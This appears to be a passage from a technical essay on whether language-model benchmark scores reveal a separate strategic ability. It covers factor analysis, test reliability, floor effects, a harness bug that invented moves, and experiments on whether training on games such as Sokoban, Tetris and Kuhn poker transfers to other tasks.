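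Including specialised models can also help a separate factor appear. Ruan and colleagues' third component mainly reflected programming, and their sample included two model families trained on code, StarCoder and CodeLlama. Those families probably helped the component appear, and a few families trained to play games could do the same for a strategy factor.

**Reasoning settings.** Many recent models can think for longer or shorter before answering, and leaderboards often list each setting separately. If longer thinking helps with planning and mathematics but not with recalling facts, separate rows for each setting raise the correlation between planning and mathematics scores. Keeping only each model's best setting removes this effect. Which is better depends on whether the user wants to choose a setting or a model. In Zhu's data, the choice had little effect on prediction. Three factors predicted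 slightly better than a plain average, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 with settings listed separately and by 0.038 with one row per model.

A single outlier can create a correlation between two tests. Suppose that eleven models have unrelated scores on the tests, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and a twelfth scores 6 points below their average on both. The correlation across all twelve is 0.75. An outlier that is weak at everything enlarges the general factor and makes a strategic cluster harder to see. An outlier that does badly only in games, perhaps because it can't produce moves in the format the harness requires, is enough to create a strategic cluster.

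Epoch AI's second component, with Claude models at one end and OpenAI models at the other, reflects differences between the two families. In a sample of only Claude models, whatever sets the whole family apart would not affect the correlations. The models would differ mainly in size and release date, and the general factor would probably look larger.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared people's judgements of four Llama 2 chat models with the models' benchmark scores. It divided the evaluations into three groups by how they correlated. Results from four models can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so the groups may reflect these four models more than the skills behind the evaluations.

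### Refitting on other samples

The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on different subsets of models. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a collection of creativity benchmarks, did this for 83 models scored in six domains. One factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance, and it remained stable when the researchers refitted it on 500 random subsets of 60 models. This shows that the factor doesn't depend on a few models. But any two subsets of 60 from 83 share at least 37 models, and a random subset usually has about the same range of ability as the full sample. The test therefore doesn't show whether the factor would be the same among the strongest models alone.

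Krakauer left out one model at a time. With four benchmarks, this rotated the weights of the first component by at most 0.19 degrees. With five, it rotated them by 1.9 degrees on average, and by more than 3 degrees when GPT-4, DeepSeek R1 or DeepSeek V3 was left out. This suggests that the general factor depends little on any single model. It doesn't show whether a strategic factor is stable, because the first component can stay the same while a cluster appears or disappears, as in the four-task example.

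A small sample of models can be more informative if the models are chosen deliberately. Ruan and colleagues searched for the combinations of model families that should give the smallest prediction error. Twelve models chosen this way gave roughly the same predictions as the full set of 47, and much better ones than twelve chosen at random. One recommended set runs from Falcon 1B to Falcon 180B and also includes Llama 2, Llama 3 and code-trained DeepSeek models. This wide range suits their aim of predicting strong models' scores from those of weaker models. To test whether strategic skill separates the leading models from one another, an analyst would need to include many models of similar general ability from different developers, and check that the second factor still appears when each developer's models are left out in turn.

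## How the choice and noisiness of tasks change the factors

The tasks in a score table affect the factors as much as the models do. An analyst decides which tasks to include and how often each model attempts them, and either decision can make a strategic ability appear or disappear even if the models stay the same.

### The mix of tasks

In the four-task example, the two exams and the two strategic tasks all loaded 0.87 on the first principal component. Suppose that the analyst adds six more exams that behave like the first two. Any two exams still correlate at 0.8, the two strategic tasks still correlate at 0.8, and an exam still correlates with a strategic task at 0.6. All eight exams then have the same weight *a* and both strategic tasks the same weight *b*, so the eigenvalue equation reduces to

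$$\lambda a = 6.6a + 1.2b,\qquad \lambda b = 4.8a + 1.8b$$

where 6.6, for example, is 1 + 7 × 0.8. The larger solution is λ = 7.59, with *b* equal to 0.83*a*. Converted to loadings, this gives 0.90 for the exams and 0.75 for the strategic tasks.

| Exams | Strategic tasks | Exam loading | Strategic loading | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 75% | 15% |
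| 8 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 76% | 8% |
| Very many | 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 80% | Near 0% |

The first component moves towards whichever kind of task there is more of. With eight exams, it accounts for 56 per cent of the variance in a strategic task, down from 75 per cent, so a reader of the loadings might conclude that strategy depends less on general ability than exams do. With eight strategic tasks, they would conclude the opposite. The contrast between exams and strategic tasks also shrinks from 15 to 8 per cent of the variance, although no correlation has changed.

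Loadings from different tables are hard to compare because the tables contain different tasks. Only five of the 59 benchmarks on Epoch AI's list involve games or game puzzles, so a first component from those scores mostly reflects exams, coding and office work. GENSTRAT's table contains fifty card games and no exams.

A model with a general factor and a group factor for each type of task avoids this problem, because loadings of 0.77 on the general factor and 0.45 on the group factors reproduce the correlations whatever the mix of tasks. But estimating these loadings requires enough tasks of each type in the table.

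### Why a strategic factor needs three tasks

Suppose the exams have already established how much each strategic task depends on general ability. If general ability then leaves a correlation of 0.2 between the card game and the negotiation unexplained, that remainder determines only the product of their loadings on the strategic factor.

Now add Sokoban, with a remainder of 0.24 with the card game and 0.30 with the negotiation. There are three equations for three loadings, and the card game's loading follows from

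$$b_1^2=\frac{(b_1b_2)(b_1b_3)}{b_2b_3}=\frac{0.20\times 0.24}{0.30}=0.16$$

so it is 0.4. The negotiation then has a loading of 0.5 and Sokoban 0.6, with no need to assume that any loadings are equal.

Three tasks are enough to estimate the factor but not to test it, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive remainders. Four tasks have six remainders but only four loadings. If a single factor explains them, then, for example, the remainder for tasks 1 and 2 times the remainder for tasks 3 and 4 must equal the remainder for tasks 1 and 3 times the remainder for tasks 2 and 4. Real scores can violate this equality, for instance if two planning tasks share something that two negotiation tasks don't.

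Estimates from three tasks are also unstable in small samples. If the remainder between Sokoban and the negotiation were 0.03 instead of 0.30, the formula would give an impossible squared loading of 1.6. With ten models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.17, so errors of this size would be fairly common.

The same counting applies to the groups of tasks. In the example, the exam and strategic factors correlate at 0.75, which fixes only the product of their loadings on the general factor. The size of the strategic factor therefore depended on how the analyst defined general ability. A third group of tasks, such as long pieces of office work, would determine each loading separately. *lmgame-Bench* has enough planning games and enough other benchmarks for such a factor model, but its eight language models are far too few to fit it.

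### What noise does to a correlation

Suppose that each observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus an error *E*, and that the errors are independent of the true scores and of one another. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

Independent errors add variance to each test but no covariance between tests. The covariance of two observed scores therefore equals the covariance of the true scores, and only the standard deviations in the denominator of the correlation grow. Since the standard deviation of *T* is √ρ times that of *X*,

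$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

If a game with a reliability of 0.5 and an exam with a reliability of 0.95 have a true correlation of 0.8, their observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.95) = 0.55. The exam then appears to account for 30 per cent of the variation in game scores instead of 64 per cent, and an analyst who ignores the noise may mistake the difference for a separate ability.

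Principal component analysis makes this mistake more likely. Suppose three exams with a reliability of 0.95 and one game with a reliability of 0.5 all measure exactly the same ability. The exams correlate at 0.95 with one another and at 0.69 with the game. The second component then accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, more than eight times as much as either of the last two, and the game dominates it. This component consists almost entirely of the game's noise, though it looks like a measure of game-playing ability. Factor analysis correctly finds one factor, with loadings of 0.97 for the exams and 0.71 for the game, and assigns the rest of the game's variance to the game alone.

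Noise can also hide a real strategic cluster. In the four-task example, if the correlations are the true ones and reliability is 0.5 for both strategic tasks and 0.95 for both exams, the observed correlation between the card game and the negotiation is only 0.40. Each also correlates with the exams at 0.41, so the strategic tasks seem no closer to each other than to mathematics. The general factor alone would predict a correlation of 0.30 between the two strategic tasks, so the cluster still exists, but the correlation that the general factor doesn't explain has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10. An analyst would need roughly four times as many models to detect it.

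Repeated runs reduce the problem. Averaging *k* runs divides the error variance by *k* and leaves the true variance alone, so a test with a single-run reliability of ρ reaches

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If one run of a task has a reliability of 0.5, averaging two runs raises it to 0.67, four to 0.80 and nineteen to 0.95. When the reliabilities of two tasks, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are known, analysts can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by √(ρ₁ρ₂), as Spearman did with the Latin and French exams.

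### Measuring the noise in games

The scores in *lmgame-Bench* allow an estimate of reliability because most models played five of the six games three times. Eight models did so both with and without the harness. The expensive o1 and o3 mostly played once, and every model played Ace Attorney only once. For each of the five games, the average squared standard deviation across runs, divided by three, estimates the error variance of a model's average score. Subtracting this from the variance between the eight averages gives an estimate of the true variance.

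| Game | Reliability without harness | Reliability with harness |
|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Tetris | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 2048 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Sokoban | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.42 | 0 |

These figures are rough because they rest on three runs and eight models, but the harness clearly matters for Candy Crush. If the game measured exactly the same ability as an exam with a reliability of 0.95, their scores would correlate at only 0.70 without the harness and 0.93 with it.

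The eight models' scores on Super Mario Bros with the harness differ by less than run-to-run noise alone would usually produce. The game's weak correlation with the other five games is therefore not evidence of a separate skill.

The reported comparison with random play supports the same conclusion overall. Among models that accept images, 60 per cent of runs beat random play without the harness and 86.7 per cent did with it. But a model can fail to beat random play without being noisy. In 2048, random moves score about 100, while without the harness Llama 4 Maverick scored 45, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 and GPT-4o 70. These models were consistently worse than chance, which separated them well from the others. The harness raised all three to between 106 and 108. All eight models then scored between 106 and 121, so the same amount of noise obscured more of the difference between them.

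A harness also changes what a game measures. Giving o4-mini a text description of the Sokoban board raised its average from 1.3 levels to 5.3, while giving it a memory of earlier moves left the average at 1.3, so its score without the harness depended heavily on reading the picture. If two games both require reading pictures, models that read them badly will fail at both. The errors in the two games will then be correlated, although the formula assumes they are independent, and the games will share a factor that has nothing to do with strategy.

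The wording of the prompt also adds error to the scores. The researchers found that changing the prompt could move a score by more than one standard deviation, even when they had tuned each prompt by hand. An automated search for better prompts reduced the variation in scores between prompts on the game 2048 by 34 to 64 per cent.

### Floors and ceilings

A test has a *floor effect* when it is so hard that many models score zero, and it can't distinguish models that can almost do the task from those that are nowhere close. High reliability doesn't rule out a floor effect, because a model that scores zero three times in a row is perfectly consistent. Without the harness, seven of the ten models that could play Sokoban solved no levels, yet the game had a reliability of 0.95.

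When many models score zero on a task, its correlations with other tests shrink. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, that the weakest 70 per cent of models score zero, and that the others score in proportion to how far their ability exceeds the threshold. Even with no noise, the score would correlate with ability at only 0.74, so a true correlation of 0.8 between ability and an exam would appear as about 0.59.

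Floors are more dangerous than noise because they can create a factor. If two games both have this floor and measure the same ability as two exams, the games correlate perfectly with each other, and so do the exams, but each game correlates with each exam at 0.74. This is the same pattern as in the four-task example, so a factor analysis would find a strategic group factor even though the games differ from the exams only in being harder. Independent noise can't create such a factor, because it lowers the correlation between the games too.

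Ceilings have the same effect at the top of the scale. Old exams on which most leading models score above 95 per cent separate only the weaker models. If an exam distinguished only models in the bottom half and a game only models in the top half, their scores would correlate at 0.47, even with a single underlying ability and no noise. A table that combines ageing exams with new, difficult games comes fairly close to this extreme.

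Long tasks easily produce floors, where many weak models score at or near zero. If one mistake ruins a puzzle that takes 50 moves, a model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time solves it in 61 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each move right 95 per cent of the time solves it in only 8 per cent. Adding easier levels or shorter puzzles spreads out the weak models' scores again. Transforming the scores doesn't help, since no formula can separate models that all scored zero.

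### Answers that no model gave

Errors in the software that runs a game can do more damage than noise. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined 1,855 games between seven models and withdrew several of their own earlier findings. Their games were meant to measure separate social and strategic skills:

- In Text-Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident the partner's guess will be.
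- In Strategic Claim, each player has a secret number from 1 to 6, may claim a higher one, and decides when to challenge the other's claim.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players exchange messages and then choose to cooperate or defect, for 15 rounds.
- In Say the Same Thing, the players try to arrive at the same word.

A sealed-bid auction served as a comparison that requires strategy but no model of the other player's mind.

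The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), including the model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini often used up the limit before answering, and the software silently replaced the empty answers with fixed moves. In Strategic Claim this happened in 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's turns and 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded defection for 78 per cent of Kimi K2's turns. Defecting against a cooperative partner scores higher than cooperating, so Kimi K2 beat the models that did answer, and the first version of the study described it as a skilled strategist. In the auction, the replacement bid was the theoretically optimal one, so a model that gave no answer looked like an expert bidder.

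The first version had also reported that models good at bluffing were bad at reading a partner, with a correlation of −0.95. Pechon-Elkins and Chun re-estimated the ratings with a better method, then removed the invalid answers.

| Pair of skills | All recorded moves, 7 models | Valid moves only | Models left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a partner and bluffing | −0.81 | −0.36 | 4 |
| Bluffing and managing trust | −0.82 | +0.04 | 5 |
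| Reading a partner and managing trust | +0.39 | +0.89 | 5 |

The results for recorded moves look like a trade-off between separate abilities. The results for valid moves weakly suggest a general ability, but the figure of +0.89 rests on five models and isn't significant after correction for the number of tests. With four models, even perfectly matching rankings would have a *p*-value of 0.083. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can't settle which interpretation is right.

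Dropping the models that didn't answer would not have been enough, because the remaining models' original ratings included matches against opponents whose moves the software had made up. In Strategic Claim, such matches had raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. For the four models left in the first row, the correlation is −0.98 with their original ratings and −0.36 with ratings recalculated from valid games.

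Two of the tests had further faults. In Say the Same Thing, both players always receive the same score, so the game can't measure whether one model is better than another. In Strategic Claim, the first version used a bluffing rate of 0.34 on low numbers as the theoretical target, but an exact solution gives 0.67. Observed rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.73. The model that bluffed least is closer to the old target than the model that bluffed most, but much further from the correct one.

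Prompt wording greatly changed how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku bluffed on about 59 per cent of low numbers under three descriptions of the same rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 per cent under the original description and on 65 to 67 per cent under two drier ones. Claude Haiku therefore bluffed far more often than GPT-4o-mini under the original wording, but slightly less often under the other two. Only the original wording used the word "bluff", but the drier versions also displayed the permitted claims more prominently, so it is unclear which difference caused the change. Each model played only ten games per wording, but the change in GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate is far larger than the sampling error.

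Repeating the game with the same prompt wouldn't reveal this kind of error. A bluffing rate could have a reliability close to 1 by that test and still depend on the wording as much as on the model. A better estimate of reliability would vary both the prompt and the random seed, and count as true variance only the differences between models that persist across changes in both.

### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

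One response to these problems is to stop deriving abilities from correlations. The ADeLe Team, which developed a system called AI evaluation with Demand Levels, says that factor analysis needs a stable population and tests that cover a wide range of abilities, and that studies of people meet these conditions but studies of AI models usually don't. If nearly every model of a generation has some ability, or nearly every model lacks it, factor analysis can't find it because the models don't differ in it. The team says that changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks are the main reason why Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić one, and Epoch AI two.

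The reasoning is sound and describes ceilings and floors in ability itself, but it explains only part of that disagreement, which also came from rotation and from different rules for how many factors to keep. Contrary to the team's other argument, the uneven performance of language models is consistent with their having only one to three abilities, because a factor model allows for unevenness in the variance specific to each task.

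*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the abilities in advance, using 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

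For Llama 3.1 405B, this level is 4.3. The model answers 62 per cent of the selected questions correctly. If the researchers repeated the hardest questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40 per cent, but the estimate would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the estimate either. The method avoids the problem with the first component, whose loadings depend on how many tasks of each kind the analyst includes.

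The choice of questions still matters when they are rated by the abilities they demand. Questions that demand a lot of scientific knowledge may also demand a moderate amount of logic, and how much will vary with the benchmarks they come from. Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, their method assigned the first a higher chance of success 84 per cent of the time. This fell to 75 per cent when the questions came from a benchmark that the method hadn't seen.

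None of the 18 scales measures planning. The closest are logical reasoning (which covers following rules and procedures), spatial reasoning, and critical thinking (which includes keeping track of several lines of thought). Another scale, volume, rises with the time a person would need for a task, so it measures how long the task is but not how far ahead a person has to think. Sokoban would probably score on all of these scales.

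Social reasoning has its own scale, "mind modelling and social cognition", which covers reasoning about what other people believe, want and feel. A classic question about where someone will look for an object that another person has moved rates about 4. Most of the benchmarks have no such questions, and the ability estimates for this scale are based on only about 300. Reasoning models did noticeably better on them than other models, but Zhou and colleagues advise caution because there are so few questions. They also note that few of the tasks involve interaction, and predicting what a character in a story believes is quite different from bluffing an opponent who is trying to predict the bluff.

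Games appear among the examples that illustrate the levels. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) places working out tactics in Chinese chess without having played it before at level 3 of learning and abstraction, and grasping how Go differs from chess at level 4. It places estimating one's chance of winning a poker hand against five familiar opponents at the top of the scale for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. These placements divide strategic play among more general abilities by definition, so no score could show that the division is wrong.

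The researchers could test it by adding a planning scale, rating the moves or levels of several games on that scale, and checking whether it improves predictions for games left out of the fitting. The 18 ability estimates could also still be correlated across models, and measuring how strongly would require the same factor analysis methods.

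## Shared ability or shared training effort

A general factor describes how scores vary together but doesn't explain why, because very different causes can produce the same correlations. The cause matters most for tasks that developers haven't trained their models on. If one ability underlies all the scores, a strong model should also have an advantage in a game it wasn't trained to play. If developers have instead improved many separate abilities at the same time, the strong model may have no advantage in that game.

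### Thomson's overlapping skills

Spearman took the positive correlations among his schoolboys' marks as evidence of a common mental function. In 1916 the English educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such a pattern can arise without one. He generated test scores by throwing dice. Some tests shared dice, but no die counted towards every test, and the correlations still formed the pattern that Spearman had attributed to a general factor. Thomson later argued that each mental test samples a very large number of small, independent elements.

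Suppose that a task's score is the sum of the small skills it uses, and that the skills are independent and vary equally. If tasks *i* and *j* use *nᵢ* and *nⱼ* skills and have *nᵢⱼ* of them in common, only the common ones contribute to the covariance, so

$$r_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and each of four tasks uses 600 of them, picked at random. Any two tasks then share about 360 skills, so all six correlations are 360/600 = 0.6. The first principal component accounts for 70 per cent of the variance, and a one-factor model with loadings of 0.77 fits perfectly. All four tasks have about 130 skills in common, but these skills are independent of one another, so they don't form an ability in any ordinary sense.

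A high score on the factor still means having more of the 1,000 skills than others do, because each task also correlates at 0.77 with the total of all the skills. That total predicts performance well on a fifth task chosen in the same way, although it doesn't cause anything.

Overlap can also produce an apparent strategic cluster. If the card game and the negotiation share 480 skills instead of 360, and so do the two exams, the correlations become 0.8 within the pairs and 0.6 across them, the same as in the four-task example. The strategic group factor then reflects the 120 skills that the card game and the negotiation share beyond the number expected by chance.

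John Carroll, whose 1993 theory rests on more than 460 sets of test data, argued that the factors are more than artefacts of the mathematics and probably reflect physiological differences, such as how fast nerves fire. Psychologists who treat the factor as real can also reasonably point out that it stays much the same from one set of tests to another and links tests with no visible content in common, such as telling tones apart and translating Latin. Explaining this by overlap requires assuming shared elements that nobody can list, and a theory that can assume as much overlap as it needs can fit any correlation. A defender of Thomson can answer that the common mental energy Spearman proposed is just as invisible. Correlations can't settle the matter because both accounts fit them equally well.

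### Epoch's two explanations

Language models allow a further explanation, because a company decides what each one will be good at. Epoch AI's essay on principal components describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the contingent world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

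Both have precedents. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Language models trained mainly to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks without special training for each.

Shared training effort can produce correlated scores without the overlapping skills in Thomson's model. Suppose that four tasks use separate skills, and that a model's score on each is the developer's general effort plus something specific to the task. If effort has a variance of 1.5 across models and the specific part has a variance of 1, any two tasks correlate at 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. Three different mechanisms thus produce the same table of correlations, but they differ in how training a model on the card game alone would affect its scores on the other tasks.

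| Explanation | Source of the 0.6 correlation | Gain on each other task when training adds 10 points to the card game |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Every task loads 0.77 on it | 10, if the training raises the ability itself |
| Overlapping small skills | Any two tasks share 360 of their 600 skills | 6 |
| Separate skills, shared effort | Better-resourced developers improve everything more | 0 |

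Real training results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. A model could learn tricks that work only in the card game, and its other scores would then stay the same even if a single ability existed. A gain on another task fits both of the first two rows. Telling those rows apart requires several other tasks. A single ability should raise scores more on tasks with higher general loadings, while overlap should raise scores on tasks that resemble the trained one.

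Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because its second component showed Claude models standing out at the work Anthropic had concentrated on. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training material for particular industries stronger evidence, but developers might buy this material even if training carried over well to other work. Both worlds are extremes, and the second component already rules out the purest version of the deep world, in which no developer could make a model lopsided.

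### Achievement and generality

Ilić and Gignac raise a similar doubt about their own general factor. They suggest that it may reflect efficient information processing that helps with all tasks, but concede that it may instead measure "artificial general achievement", meaning mastery of what the models have practised. By the definition Gignac proposed in earlier work, a test of intelligence must be novel to the test-taker.

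They borrow a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts on human intelligence would write a new battery of IQ tests, which a machine could take at two levels. At the first, its builders could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second, the machine would have to organise the information itself, using only what its builders had programmed beforehand. Detterman would count only success at the second level as intelligence.

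Ilić and Gignac think that language models may partly meet this standard, because developers know that they shouldn't train on the benchmarks themselves. This safeguard is weak because a developer can leave out every question in a mathematics benchmark and still train on thousands of problems of the same kind. The resulting score would be an achievement by Ilić and Gignac's definition.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the question of intelligence altogether. They define the *generality* of a model *M* as its expected performance over a range of tasks,

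$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

where *f* is the score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q* says how much each task counts. The definition makes no mention of a hidden capacity behind the scores. Dhar and colleagues call belief in such a capacity *realism*, and argue that evaluators have no need of it. As evidence they show that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which people often treat as a test of intelligence, follow a different pattern from their ratings on LMArena.

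An average of this kind is compatible with all three rows of the table above, which is both useful and limiting. It summarises the tasks in *Q* but gives no reason to expect any particular result on a task outside *Q*. Dhar and colleagues try to show that realism is dispensable with a story about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality gets a representation that transfers to all three sports, while the one who assumes an "athletic intelligence" fails. But a representation that transfers to every sport is hard to distinguish from athletic ability, so the story assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

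The paper's second measure is more concretely flawed, because it can score a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. It takes the curve of a model's success rate against task difficulty and defines generality as one divided by the spread of that curve. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 2, another solves every task up to difficulty 4, and neither solves anything beyond its limit. The formula gives the weaker model a generality of 1.22 and the stronger one 0.43, although the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can.

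### Training on Sokoban and Tetris

Training experiments can show more than correlations because the researcher changes one ability and measures how others respond. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), models that did better at visual puzzles in toy games also did better at visual reasoning about real scenes, but adding a solved game example to the prompt lowered accuracy on the real scenes by 1.34 points on average. This is a weak test of what training would do, since one example showing only the final answer teaches a model far less than training does.

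*lmgame-Bench* trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. One copy practised Sokoban on a six-by-six board, and the other practised Tetris on a four-by-four board with two shapes. The paper then tested both copies on other tasks, including BIRD, where a model writes database queries, and WebShop, where it finds and buys products on a simulated website.

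| Task (score in %) | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one shape | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

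The researchers conclude that planning skills carry over to similar tasks and that mathematics and coding need something else. This pattern is hard to explain with a single ability that raises every score. The arithmetic score had only about ten points left to gain, but the BIRD score fell despite having plenty of room to rise.

The case for a transferable planning skill is weaker than it looks. Sokoban practice added 12.9 points to Sokoban itself and 20.5 to the 2D version of Blocksworld, but nothing to the text version, where a better planner should have gained. The three versions appear to differ mainly in how they lay out the stacks of blocks. Before this practice, the model solved nearly two thirds of the problems in the text version but only 9 per cent in the 2D version, so it may have learned to read positions on a grid. WebShop has no grid, but like Sokoban it takes many turns, and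 practice at giving one valid action after another could explain the model's gain there.

### Self-play and mathematics

Other researchers report that training on games does improve models' mathematics. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by *self-play*, in which one model plays both sides of a game and learns from who wins. The games were noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two knowledge exams.

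| Starting model | Earlier training | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Continues text | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Continues text | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Continues text | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Follows instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasons at length | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to habits of thought that are useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one. A language model classified the transcripts and labelled 72 per cent of the games late in training and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions as using case-by-case analysis. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the mathematics solutions.

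In the table, the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already had further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the base models' gain may also come from learning to set out their reasoning and finish with an answer. A base model may know a good deal of mathematics and still fail to do this, and almost any practice at it would raise its scores.

Liu and colleagues' game results point the same way. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained base model won an average of 18.7 per cent of its matches over six games, and the model trained on three of those games won 59.5 per cent. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6 per cent. In Pig Dice, which none of the models had practised, the base model won 0.2 per cent, while the instruction-tuned model and a model trained only on noughts and crosses each won 97.6 per cent. Training on noughts and crosses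 probably taught the model to take part, since it can hardly have taught the strategy of a dice game.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, failed to reproduce the result when they ran Liu and colleagues' published code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model got 45 per cent right and the untrained one 50 per cent. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent. The drop of two problems could be chance, but the trained model's 18 correct answers are well short of the 24 or 25 that the original result implies.

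Feng and colleagues reached 60 per cent with their own method, in which GPT-4 judges the reasoning in each game. A winning transcript keeps its full reward if it lists cases and computes expected values, but loses much of it if it relies on game-specific knowledge such as "King beats Queen". The result is weaker evidence for transfer from games because the method directly rewards a mathematical style.

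In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative controls. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play games against itself or solve ordinary problems, and trained smaller models to imitate its written answers, a process called *distillation*. The training sets were equal in length, and the scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

| What the small model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
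|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Game moves without the reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| Reasoning about mathematics, logic and spatial problems | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Reasoning in Liu and colleagues' three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Reasoning in a larger set with 26 new games | 62.5 | 47.9 |

The base model's gains came from training on reasoning, and the subject of that reasoning made little difference. About 1,000 game transcripts were enough to reach 62.3, and more barely helped, as one would expect if the training mostly brought out something the model could already do. Self-play after the imitation stage added 1.9 points with the three original games and, with the larger set, 0.2 or 2.4 depending on the training method.

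Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, gained nothing from the three games but over ten points from the ordinary problems. But GLM-4-9B, also instruction-tuned, gained similar amounts from both, rising from 54.3 to 62.7 with the three games and to 61.8 with ordinary problems.

The content of the games mattered for mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 per cent after training on the larger set, against 39.6 with the three original games. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games score hands by arithmetic, with sums, remainders and targets to hit. This fits Thomson's kind of explanation, in which practice at one task helps another to the extent that both use the same small skills.

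### Why the experiments disagree

At least three differences could explain why Liu and colleagues found gains in mathematics and *lmgame-Bench* did not. First, *lmgame-Bench* started from a model that already followed instructions, and such models also gained little in Liu and colleagues' study. Second, it tested school arithmetic, on which the model already scored 89.5 per cent, while Liu and colleagues used competition problems, which left far more room for improvement. Third, pushing boxes in *lmgame-Bench* calls for less calculation than playing poker in Liu and colleagues' study. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as high as all three games together.

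None of these experiments varies the three conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Separating them would require training the same model on Sokoban in one run and on Kuhn poker in another, then testing both versions on the same hard mathematics problems.

Written reasoning is probably necessary for transfer, but it isn't sufficient. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained models on one of four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and WebShop, and tested them on the others. Without step-by-step reasoning, performance on the unpractised tasks collapsed in several runs, even where it was slightly better on the practised one. When Liu and colleagues left out a correction for the advantage of playing first or second, their model stopped reasoning in writing and its benchmark scores fell. But the *lmgame-Bench* models also wrote out their reasoning, and their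 mathematics didn't improve.

### Strategic tasks that nobody trained on

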